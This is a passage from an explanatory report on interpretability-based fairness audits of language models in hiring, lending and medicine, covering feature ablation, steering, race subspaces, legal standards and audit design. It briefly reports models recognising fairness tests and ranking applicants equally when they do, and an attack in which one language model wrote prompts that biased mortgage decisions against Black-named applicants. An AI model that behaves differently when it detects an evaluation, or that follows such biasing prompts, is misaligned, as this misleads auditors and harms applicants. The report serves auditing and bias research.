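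| Features ablated | Chosen by | Change in bias | Accuracy on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | attribution | −6% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Gender | correlation | −4% | 87.3% → 87.5% |
| Race | attribution | −34% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Race | correlation | +24% | 94.9% → 95.2% |
| Education | attribution | +76% | not applicable |
| Education | correlation | −31% | not applicable |

The race and gender features in this table came from the name tasks. Ablating the features that tracked race most closely made the stereotypes worse, and ablating the race features on both lists nearly doubled the measured bias. So a feature that passes validation against race labels may be a poor choice for removing racial bias.

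The small average improvement for gender came almost entirely from three professions (cook, CEO and supervisor), and most of the others didn't change.

For education, attribution produced the opposite of what the researchers wanted. After the ablation, the model almost always answered "Bachelor". The share of bachelor's degrees in its answers for teachers rose from 75% to 100%, and the share of master's degrees for counsellors fell from 75% to zero. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse: the model falls back on the most common answer once it loses the information that distinguished the professions.

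The successful education edit also produced some odd answers. After the correlation-based ablation, 12% of the answers for teachers were "High school" and 29% of those for lawyers were "Bachelor". The divergence improved because the answers were more spread out, but individual answers were not necessarily more sensible.

The most influential features for race and gender responded to dates, numbers, programming code and technical language. Shan and Mueller interpret them as signs of formal writing that the model associates with certain groups. But their prompts were bare lists of names or jobs, so these features might also help the model format the list correctly. The changes in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output is under another model, are consistent with this. Ablating features chosen by attribution raised perplexity by 30% on average, compared with 4% for features chosen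 by correlation.

The results also depended on the format. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every race ablation increased bias and reduced accuracy. The choice of method barely mattered on a separate pronoun test of 240 sentences that go against gender stereotypes, where accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with attribution and to 79% with correlation.

### SHIFT and the profession classifier

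A method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) produced better results. In SHIFT, a person inspects the features that most affect a classifier and ablates those unrelated to the task. Its developers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

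"Sparse Feature Circuits" found 67 influential features in Pythia-70M, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and ablated those. A later reply repeated the test with much simpler edits.

| Version | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 62% | 24% |
| Random features ablated | 62% | 24% |
| SHIFT | 89% | 76% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93% | 89% |
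| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93% | 92% |
| Reply: 10 features ablated right after the embedding | 86% | 72% |
| Reply: gendered words deleted, no SAE | 94% | 89% |

The random ablations make this convincing evidence that the chosen features mattered. The reply's objection is about what kind of features they were. The embedding is the model's first step and only looks up a list of numbers for each token, so a feature found there can respond to the word "she" but not to anything the model computes from context. Removing ten of these embedding features worked almost as well as removing all 55 chosen features. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies worked even better, although that classifier read an earlier layer than SHIFT's. At SHIFT's layer, the same deletion gave 86.5%.

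The reply concludes only that this dataset is too easy to show that a model needs SAE features, not that SHIFT is a bad method. SHIFT has the advantage that nobody has to know the unwanted signal in advance. A bank worried about gendered pronouns can delete them, but it needs help with the proxies that remain.

### Race and gender directions in hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested an edit on decisions about whole résumés. They gave language models the same résumé with names typical of Black or White, male or female applicants and asked whether to interview the person. All the prompts warned against bias. In a simple version of the task, interview rates barely differed between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only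 the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently in favour of Black applicants over White applicants and women over men.

The résumés were otherwise identical, so the gaps already showed that the models were using the names. Karvonen and Marks then neutralised the internal representations of race and gender in four open models. For each attribute and layer, they averaged the activations for each group over a set of synthetic examples and took the difference between the averages. They divided this by each activation's standard deviation, so that a few highly variable activations would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u. For every new activation vector v, the edit was

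v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If one group averages 2 and the other 6, then b is 4. An applicant at 7 and an applicant at 1 both move to 4, and everything perpendicular to u stays the same.

Applying this edit at every token in every layer reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all tests and usually below 1. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and where there had been no bias, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. Setting the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

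The directions came from examples that stated race or signalled it through names, but they also worked on anonymised résumés that mentioned a college. Models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over applicants affiliated with Georgetown or Emory, and the edit removed most of this gap. Colleges also differ in prestige and specialisation, so the gap alone would not prove that the models inferred race. The edit's effect makes it much more likely that they did, because the race directions came from unrelated data.

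As with the hospital patients, the model's written reasoning did not reveal what influenced its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged either one.

### Race subspaces that depend on the prompt

Other models have been harder to edit. Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two smaller models decide on invented college and job applications that signalled race through the applicant's name (*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*). Gemma 2B accepted 62% of White college applicants and 50% of Black applicants with the same qualifications.

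Instead of averaging groups, Nguyen and Tan trained a search for a race subspace, a set of 500 directions in the model's 2,048-dimensional activations. The search takes two applicants, s and t, and replaces t's position in the subspace with that of s:

h′ = P⊥ h(t) + P h(s)

Here P keeps the part of the activations inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace so that the swap changes the decision in the same way as giving t the name from s would. With the best subspace for college admissions, the swap did this 85% of the time.

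To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races. They measured bias by giving the same qualifications to applicants of four races and calculating the standard deviation of the four decisions, multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if all four get the same decision and 50 if the model accepts two and rejects two. The last three pairs of rows in the table show whether a subspace from the original admissions task also reduces bias in other settings.

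| Task | Black | Latino | Asian | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original | 50% | 52% | 58% | 62% | 13.5 |
| Admissions, averaged | 63% | 62% | 60% | 58% | 5.8 |
| Hiring, original | 61% | 64% | 67% | 71% | 7.3 |
| Hiring, averaged | 70% | 70% | 69% | 71% | 2.7 |
| Admissions as a bulleted list, original | 37% | 40% | 42% | 44% | 9.5 |
| Admissions as a bulleted list, averaged | 5% | 5% | 1% | 4% | 3.1 |
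| Admissions with race stated, original | 57% | 71% | 68% | 19% | 22.3 |
| Admissions with race stated, averaged | 76% | 78% | 73% | 69% | 4.8 |

The race subspace transferred well from admissions to hiring but not from prose to a bulleted list, even though the change of task seems bigger than the change of format. With the bulleted list, the bias score fell because the model rejected almost everyone. When the application stated race, averaging the model's entire activations across applicants reduced bias almost as much as averaging only the race subspace, so targeting the subspace added little.

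Stating race also reversed the original bias. White applicants did best when the model had to infer race from names and by far the worst when the application stated it.

It isn't clear why the edit in the résumé study generalised better. The résumé study used larger models, and its edit used one direction per attribute at every token and layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited 500 directions at the last token of one layer. Nguyen and Tan found weaker transfer in their second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, where the best subspace reproduced the effect of a name change 72% of the time.

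### When a weaker representation goes with more bias

All these edits rely on the assumption that less information about race means less bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, describe a case where the reverse seems to hold. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and inoffensive. They tested for explicit bias by asking whether the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", and for implicit bias by asking it only to pair the words.

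Alignment cut biased answers to the explicit questions from 50% to 8%, but raised the share of implicit pairings that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64% to 91%. Random pairing would give 50%. When the task used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's share was only 39%.

The researchers suspected that the aligned model represented "black" and "white" as colours, so what it had learned about avoiding racial bias did not affect its answers. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for these words into a question asking whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model made "colour" the more likely answer, while those from the base model left the two answers almost equally likely.

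They then strengthened the racial meaning by replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced the aligned 8B model's implicit bias from 97% to 71%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of the words as racial reduced implicit bias to 42%.

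The activation result is good evidence that the model's reading of the words affects its answers. Fine-tuning is less specific, because the example answers discussed racial disparities and could have taught the model to be more careful in general. Fine-tuning all layers also had a side effect in a further bias test, where the model gave no explicit answer to 17% of questions, compared with 0.7% before.

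The implicit task may also measure something other than racial bias. If a model represents "black" as a colour, it may pair the word with "revolver" because of the colour of revolvers. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. By that definition, a model that represents race less can be more biased, but this is weak evidence about lending or hiring models that receive no ambiguous colour words.

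### Activations outside the natural range

An intervention can also create a situation that the model would never meet. Activations pushed far beyond their usual values may trigger computations that play no part in ordinary decisions. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore copy a feature's value from one real input into another. Installation copies the value from an input that shows a behaviour into a matched input that doesn't, and removal does the opposite. Both are measured against the natural difference:

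installation = (behaviour after copying in − original behaviour) / natural difference
removal = (original behaviour − behaviour after copying out) / natural difference

Suppose a model declines to answer 70% of questions about obscure people and 10% of questions about famous ones. If installing the feature's "obscure" value on the questions about famous people raises that 10% to 16%, the installation score is 6/60, or 0.1, which means the feature's natural values reproduce only a tenth of the difference.

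Che and Li examined a published feature of roughly this kind, which is active when Gemma 2 2B doesn't recognise a person, film or other entity. Strong steering with the feature makes the model decline to answer, and earlier researchers had taken that as evidence of its role. At the values the feature naturally takes, it had almost no effect. A set of 147 features for grammatical number in another model did much better on this test, so the test can find features that a model uses.

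The same problem affects a result about mortgages. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Approval rates did not differ between the two groups. But adding the average difference between the groups' activations to the model's activations for an application reversed nearly all decisions when done at the most sensitive layers. Steering worked in one direction and had little effect in the other, and a second model, Qwen2.5, showed the opposite asymmetry.

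Adding that difference once would move the average White application to the position of the average Black one. Tripathy and Buckmann added it 5 to 40 times. Changing the applicant's name, which is the more natural experiment, did not change the approval rates. Their result is therefore better evidence of a vulnerability than of discrimination in ordinary use. They also found that an attacker could exploit a vulnerability of this kind, because another language model wrote prompts that biased the decisions against applicants with Black names.

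Ahsan and Wallace's steering has a related uncertainty. They checked that the text stayed fluent, but the race feature could still have moved outside the range it reaches on real notes. Ablation isn't necessarily safer. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring task, removing the race subspace made the model reject every applicant, which gave a perfect bias score of 0. Removing 500 random directions had the same result. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes feature steering as controlled damage to the model. Comparing it with random edits of the same size helps show how much of an effect comes from damage alone.

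### Backup pathways

An intervention that doesn't change the decision, like most of Robbani's single-layer patches, may have missed a second copy of the information. Suppose a model rates a patient as high-risk if either of two features is active, and both respond to race. When both are active, the rating changes only if both are ablated.

Che and Li add a rescue test for this. They disturb an earlier part of the model so that the behaviour disappears, then restore one feature to its natural value and measure how much of the behaviour returns. In the example, restoring either feature would bring back the high rating, although removing either one alone did nothing. They count a high score on either the removal or the rescue test as evidence that the model uses the feature, because features that work only in combination can fail the rescue test.

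*Tracing the Latent Threads* gives an example of incomplete coverage. In its experiments, three language models had to infer patients' race from clinical text that contained only indirect cues, such as a country or language. Changing the neurons associated with explicit racial terms eliminated the most common wrong answer in all three models. Changing the neurons associated with indirect cues left some of the bias in place, even though the text contained only such cues.

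The failed ablations in realistic clinical tasks could have a similar cause. When Ahsan and Wallace changed the stated race, the models' answers changed, but the seven or nine features on the list accounted for little of that effect. Tripathy and Buckmann couldn't trace the racial difference in their mortgage model to particular SAE features, so an auditor who relied on a list of such features would have had nothing to ablate, even though adding that difference could reverse the model's decisions.

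## What feature evidence can support in a fairness audit

An auditor who has probed, ablated and steered a hiring model still has to relate the results to a legal standard. American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, for example by marking applicants down for being women. Proving it usually requires evidence of intent. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. An employer may be liable for it if it demands ten years of unbroken work experience, which fewer women have.

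### The legal tests in late 2026

Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the long-standing test for disparate impact. The plaintiff must show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can respond that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The disparity is measured by comparing selection rates. Feature evidence could help show that an alternative exists, for example if ablating a feature narrowed the gap in selection rates without making the model worse at predicting job performance.

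Evidence that a model uses a person's sex bears more directly on a disparate-treatment case, but a court would still have to decide what the employer intended, since an employer may not know what its model does.

The four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, is used to assess disparate impact, but it isn't the legal standard for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has itself called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

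Federal agencies moved away from disparate impact during 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allowed liability for unequal effects alone. In August, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October, the White House was reviewing a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

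The disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act have not changed, and Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that they still cover hiring by AI. But the Justice Department now reads them as covering only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". If courts adopted that reading, unequal hiring rates would no longer be enough to support a claim, and evidence that a model uses race or sex could become more important.

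The EU's AI Act classes hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk, so their developers have to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures against them. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, point to Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. A feature that affected a decision could contribute to such an explanation, but neither duty requires analysing activations. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring and credit systems, so anyone relying on these duties needs to check which timetable applies.

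### What a Local Law 144 audit contains

New York City's Local Law 144, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as a first-in-the-nation law, is much more specific. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, lists what an audit must contain "at a minimum".

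If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the results and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

The rule does not mention a model's activations. The words "at a minimum" allow an auditor to add feature evidence, but that evidence can't replace the ratios. The law also sets no passing mark, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it.

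The ratios also have weaknesses when groups are small. In the rule's example audit, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. These women are 0.7% of the applicants, and the rule lets an auditor leave a group below 2% out of the ratios if the published summary gives the reason and the group's numbers.

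Missing records can distort the results more. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published under the law up to November 2024 and found that many of the tools could be violating the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data.

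They also criticise ratios that do not match how employers use the tools. If equal shares of men and women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top 5% may still interview mostly men.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. PwC's *Independent Bias Audit* (2026) publishes the required results but reserves the right to argue that the company's tool is not covered. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement under a new commissioner with more staff and a new data analysis division.

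The rule takes the law's racial categories from a federal form, the EEO-1 report, so they may soon need a new source. According to Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, the EEOC voted on 21 July 2026 to scrap the report and invited public comment until 24 August.

### White-box sensitivity auditing

An impact ratio doesn't show whether a tool relied on sex or on something else that differs between the sexes. Cyberey and colleagues propose testing this by steering the model's representation of the attribute. Their procedure has six steps, which they illustrate with a bank that uses a language model to rate loan applicants:

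1. Describe the context. The model reads a financial profile and predicts "good" or "bad" credit risk.
2. State the requirement. Predictions should not depend on gender.
3. Write test inputs. The auditor turns the bank's tables into descriptions in plain language.
4. Extract a steering vector for gender from a separate set of texts.
5. Steer the model on each test input and record its predictions.
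6. Calculate a sensitivity score and compare it with a limit.

In step 4, they weight each text's activations by how strongly the model itself associates the text with one gender rather than the other. The labels therefore come from the model's own output probabilities, and people don't annotate the texts. Step 5 replaces the activations h at one layer with

h′ = h − ρ v̂ + λ v,  where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

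Here v is the steering vector, v̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and h₀ is the average activation for gender-neutral texts. The second term moves the applicant to the neutral position, and the third moves them away from it by a chosen amount. Suppose that neutral texts average 3 along v̂, an applicant is at 5, and v has length 4. Then ρ is 2, and the applicant moves to 3 when λ = 0, 7 when λ = 1 and −1 when λ = −1. Setting λ = ρ/‖v‖ = 0.5 leaves the applicant at 5.

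The sensitivity for one input is the rate at which the output changes along the vector:

S(x) = ∇f(h) · v

where f is the part of the model that computes the output from h. In practice, Cyberey and colleagues try 11 values of λ from −1 to 1 on every input and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the average sensitivity. If the probability of "bad" falls from 40% at the masculine end to 30% at the feminine end, the slope is −5 points, half of the total change. The model meets the requirement if the size of the slope is at most ε, a limit that the auditor has to choose. For something that should affect the decision, such as grades in university admissions, the requirement is a slope of at least ε.

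### Results against input-output tests

Cyberey and colleagues compared this method with ordinary input-output tests on four invented decision tasks. They used three general-purpose language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and, for some tasks, a model specialised in law, finance or medicine.

| Task | Material | How the input-output test varied the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Convict or acquit; life sentence or death penalty | 500 pairs of sentences, each the only evidence in a case | African American or mainstream dialect |
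| Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 German loan profiles | stated gender |
| Admit to university | profiles with grades, activities and letters | first name |
| Answer a medical exam question | patient descriptions | stated gender or ethnicity |

On the admissions and medicine tasks, most models showed differences below one percentage point with either method, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere. The methods disagreed more on the other two tasks. The table shows the credit results, where a negative number means the model predicted "bad" less often for women. The steering results come from two vectors extracted from different texts.

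| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Only the most gendered names | Nearly all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −5.1 and −4.8 | −0.7 | −4.3 | −0.5 |
| Ministral | −2.4 and −0.9 | −1.2 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 and −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 | −3.7 and −2.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The columns with names are the best argument for the method. An auditor who only changed the stated gender would have concluded that Llama 3.1 hardly used it. Steering suggested that the model did rely on gender, and a further input-output test using names that belong almost entirely to one sex confirmed this. Nobody can list every word that might act as a proxy for gender, but a steering vector can reveal reliance that the auditor's chosen words miss. The test with these names doesn't establish how large the effect is for real applicants, since the gap almost disappeared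 when the test included nearly all names.

The gender vector also passed a check against ground truth. A name's position along the vector correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of people with that name who were women, according to American records.

Steering might also have disturbed the model's use of other information. Cyberey and colleagues tested for this by estimating how much of the variance in predictions each variable, such as credit history, accounted for by itself:

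Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Steering changed this share by at most 0.01 for the five most important variables in each model, while adding names to the profiles changed it by up to 0.07. The measure assumes that the variables are independent, which is only roughly true of these data.

The conviction results are harder to interpret. A positive number here means more convictions for Black defendants.

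| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering, vector from dialect | Steering, vector from texts about identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 | +2.7 |
| Ministral | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 | +1.8 |
| Saul, a legal model | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

The two steering vectors agree in direction for every model, which Cyberey and colleagues treat as evidence for the method. But steering gives the opposite sign to the stated-race test for every model, and the agreement between the two vectors doesn't show which result is right. If a court's files stated the defendant's race, the stated-race column would better predict what these models would do.

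The race vector is also less well validated than the gender vector. In the dialect texts, the models often associated a sentence with a group other than the one on its label, so a vector built from those associations may not represent the racial categories used in an audit.

### Whether applicants reach the steered states

A steering test may put the model in states that no real applicant would produce. Cyberey and colleagues reduce this risk by scaling the vector so that λ from −1 to 1 covers the range of gender associations the model showed on a set of validation texts. But the texts for the gender vector are full of gendered traits and stereotypes, and loan applications may cover a much narrower range of associations. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the validation texts may not represent the inputs of a real audit.

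An auditor can measure the difference. Suppose real loan applications have natural positions between λ = −0.1 and 0.1. With a slope of 5.1 points, moving an applicant across this range changes the predicted probability by about 1 point, compared with 10 points across the full test. The slope would then describe what the model could do under unusual conditions, as with the mortgage model whose decisions changed only under strong steering.

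Scores also depend on the vector's scale, which makes it hard to apply a single limit to them. The legal model's sensitivity was 19.7 with one race vector and 4.6 with the other, a difference Cyberey and colleagues attribute to the vectors' different layers and scaling. With a limit of 5 points, the model would fail one audit and pass the other. A low score doesn't rule out reliance on the attribute, because the method assumes that the model represents the attribute along a straight direction. A high score indicates reliance but doesn't show which words in the application caused it.

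### The choice of audit instrument

The results of input-output tests also depend on design choices. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) tested whether the format of an audit changes its result. Earlier work on charitable aid had found that language models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the applicant's name.

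The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the published effect in the aid study.

The order of the list had a larger estimated effect than race. Candidates listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations in the rankings, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. According to the paper's abstract, audit verdicts reflect how the audit was built more than demographic bias. That claim is too strong, because the confidence interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. It is safer to conclude that list order can matter about as much as race, so an auditor who always listed White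 candidates first could mistake an effect of list order for racial bias.

Models also recognised the most common kind of test. Every model ranked four applications equally when they differed only in the applicant's name or only in a hobby. When models were asked what such a request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias, compared with 2% when the applications also differed in quality. A tie between otherwise identical applications is therefore weak evidence that a model would treat applicants fairly when their applications differ in quality.

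Vohra and Ravikiran nearly concluded that rewording the instructions reversed the racial difference. They had measured a change of −0.32, but the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. When they compared the names on the same applications, the change shrank to −0.01.

They also planted known disparities in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would detect them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 standard deviations, but could not distinguish planted effects of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Finding no bias therefore does not rule out small effects. For hiring, additional data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the published one, but the results for lending and triage did not rule out a penalty of that size.

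Small effects may be typical of current models. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. When only names and pronouns were changed, 11 models rated women and minority applicants slightly higher than White men, often by a few percentage points. This design is more precise than impact ratios because everything else about the applicant stays the same.

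White-box audits need the same precautions, because the auditor chooses the texts, the layer, the scale of the vector and the features. The auditor could also check the feature test by training a copy of the model to penalise women by a known amount and seeing whether the test detects the disparity.

### Two invented hiring systems

Suppose that two systems each screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

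| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the best gender feature | 0.95 | below 0.55 |
| Decisions changed by ablating it | 0 of 2,000 | not tested |
| Men selected | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Women selected | 300 (30%) | 210 (21%) |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 |

System 1 clearly encodes gender, which it may have inferred from names, pronouns or membership of a women's chess club. But ablating this feature changed none of 2,000 decisions, so the test gives no sign that the system uses it. The 95% upper limit on the share of similar applicants whose decisions would change is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%.

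The auditor should count the individual decisions that changed here rather than rely on selection rates. If the ablation had caused 40 rejected women to be selected and 40 selected women to be rejected, the selection rate would still be 30%, even though the feature affected 80 people.

System 1 could still use gender through another feature. An auditor could test this without looking for the feature, by changing the names and pronouns on the applications. If no decision changed, it would be much less likely that System 1 relies on those cues, but the chess club could still affect its decisions.

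Equal selection rates do not imply equal error rates either. Suppose 300 of the men and 400 of the women are qualified, and the system selects only qualified people. It then selects every qualified man and 75% of the qualified women. An auditor could not discover this from the feature's AUROC of 0.95 and would need information on qualifications.

System 2 has an impact ratio below the four-fifths threshold, although no feature predicts gender well. One explanation is that the SAE failed to isolate a gender feature that the model has. But there may be no such feature to find. Suppose the system selects everyone with at least ten years of unbroken experience, and that 30% of the men and 21% of the women have it. A feature that detects this experience perfectly predicts gender with an AUROC of only

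0.5 + (0.30 − 0.21)/2 = 0.545

An audit that looked only for features above 0.55 would therefore miss the feature responsible for the entire gap. Ablating that feature would show that the system uses unbroken experience. Whether this use is lawful depends on how much the job requires unbroken experience and whether another criterion would work equally well, and activations can't show either.

The gap of 9 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% interval is about 5 to 13. The interval for the impact ratio is 0.60 to 0.82, so the data don't quite establish that the ratio is below 0.8. With only 100 men and 100 women, the interval for the same ratio of 0.70 would be 0.43 to 1.14, which is compatible with no disparity.

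An auditor who ranked the two systems by their best gender feature would investigate the wrong one first.

### Evidence for each audit claim

A feature result can support one claim and be almost irrelevant to another. The table covers cases where a researcher has validated the feature on people whose data were not used to choose it, and has compared groups within each hospital, employer or other site.

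| Claim | Evidence needed | Does a validated feature suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes the attribute | A score above chance on independent labels, with confounders checked | Yes |
| The attribute is absent | Failure of several kinds of probe, with enough labelled cases to detect a weak signal | No |
| The model uses the attribute | A change in decisions when the auditor changes the feature within its natural range or changes the input, with random edits for comparison | No, it also needs the intervention |
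| Outcomes are unequal | Selection or error rates for each group, with intervals and a count of missing records | No, and it isn't needed |
| An edit has removed the bias | New selection and error rates after the edit, on new cases in the format the employer uses, with accuracy and overall selection rates | No |

The hardest claim to support is that a model's activations contain no information about an attribute, because another method may find the information when one fails, but the claim is sometimes easy to refute. System 2's selection rates differ by gender, so its activations must allow some prediction of gender, even if the best possible AUROC is barely above 0.545. The same reasoning applies to the disease detector whose positive rates differed between groups.

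It is also easy to conclude wrongly that an edit has removed the bias. A lower probe score shows only that the information is harder to recover. A smaller fairness gap is better evidence, but a system can close the gap by rejecting everyone, and some of the edited admissions and hiring models did so or came close. The auditor therefore needs each group's selection rate as well as the difference between them.

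To show "use", the auditor has to name the right variable, as in the loan network. In System 2, an ablation could show that the system's reliance on unbroken experience produces the gap, but not that the system relies on gender.

### What auditors can do with different access

An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can still estimate how much a model's outcomes differ between groups. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this with fewer queries. It trains two small stand-in models that match all of the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, until the two gaps are close.

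On a deliberately biased hate-speech detector, the method estimated the difference in AUROC between groups to within 0.02 after 144 queries, while sampling evenly across groups took 5,956. On a commercial model that predicted occupations from biographies, the method took 340 queries and even sampling took 1,748. The method reduces the number of queries, but the auditor still needs the correct answer and the group for every text.

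Query access has a further weakness if the company knows it is being audited. Ajarra and Basu study a company that monitors the auditor's estimate and alters its answers to hide unfairness. Their method tolerates this if the company corrupts each answer with a probability below one half. They also describe a trade-off in which the queries that make an audit reliable can reveal enough about the model for someone to copy it.

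Ablation and steering require white-box access, which gives auditors more ways to test a model and makes it harder for a company to pass the audit by training the model only on the expected questions. Companies have reasons to refuse this access, such as protecting trade secrets, and may offer to run the tests themselves.

A company can choose favourable evidence without falsifying anything. Suppose an SAE has 20 features that track gender, but only 3 of them affect decisions. The company can report that one of the other 17 has a high AUROC and that ablating it doesn't change any decisions, and every number will be correct. It could also try several layers and SAE sizes and present only the cleanest result. Gerchick and colleagues mention a similar concern about conventional audits, where auditors may select the data or models that give the most favourable ratios. Researchers have called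 this "discrimination-hacking".

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour that would limit this. The company generates the evidence using a procedure fixed in advance, which specifies the model, settings and random seeds. The auditor checks that the company followed the procedure, builds the measuring tool from one part of the evidence and tests it on another.

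The auditor also sets a tolerance beforehand and reports one of three verdicts. The fairness criterion is supported if the whole confidence interval is within the tolerance and violated if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive. With a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, the audit of System 2 would be inconclusive because the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.82. That result would be a reason to collect more data, and the company could not present it as a pass.

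Rahman and colleagues designed their procedure for image generators, but it would also suit features. The auditor would specify the layer, the SAE and the search before seeing any results, and require the company to report every feature above a stated AUROC. The company would ablate these features both individually and together, on applications supplied by the auditor.

Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped develop or distribute the tool or have a financial interest in the company, but this does not make the evidence independent. In DCWP's example, the vendor supplies the data. If the company runs the feature tests on its own computers, the auditor also needs to know that it tested the model used in hiring. The auditor could detect many substitutions by submitting some of the same applications through the ordinary hiring system and comparing the decisions.
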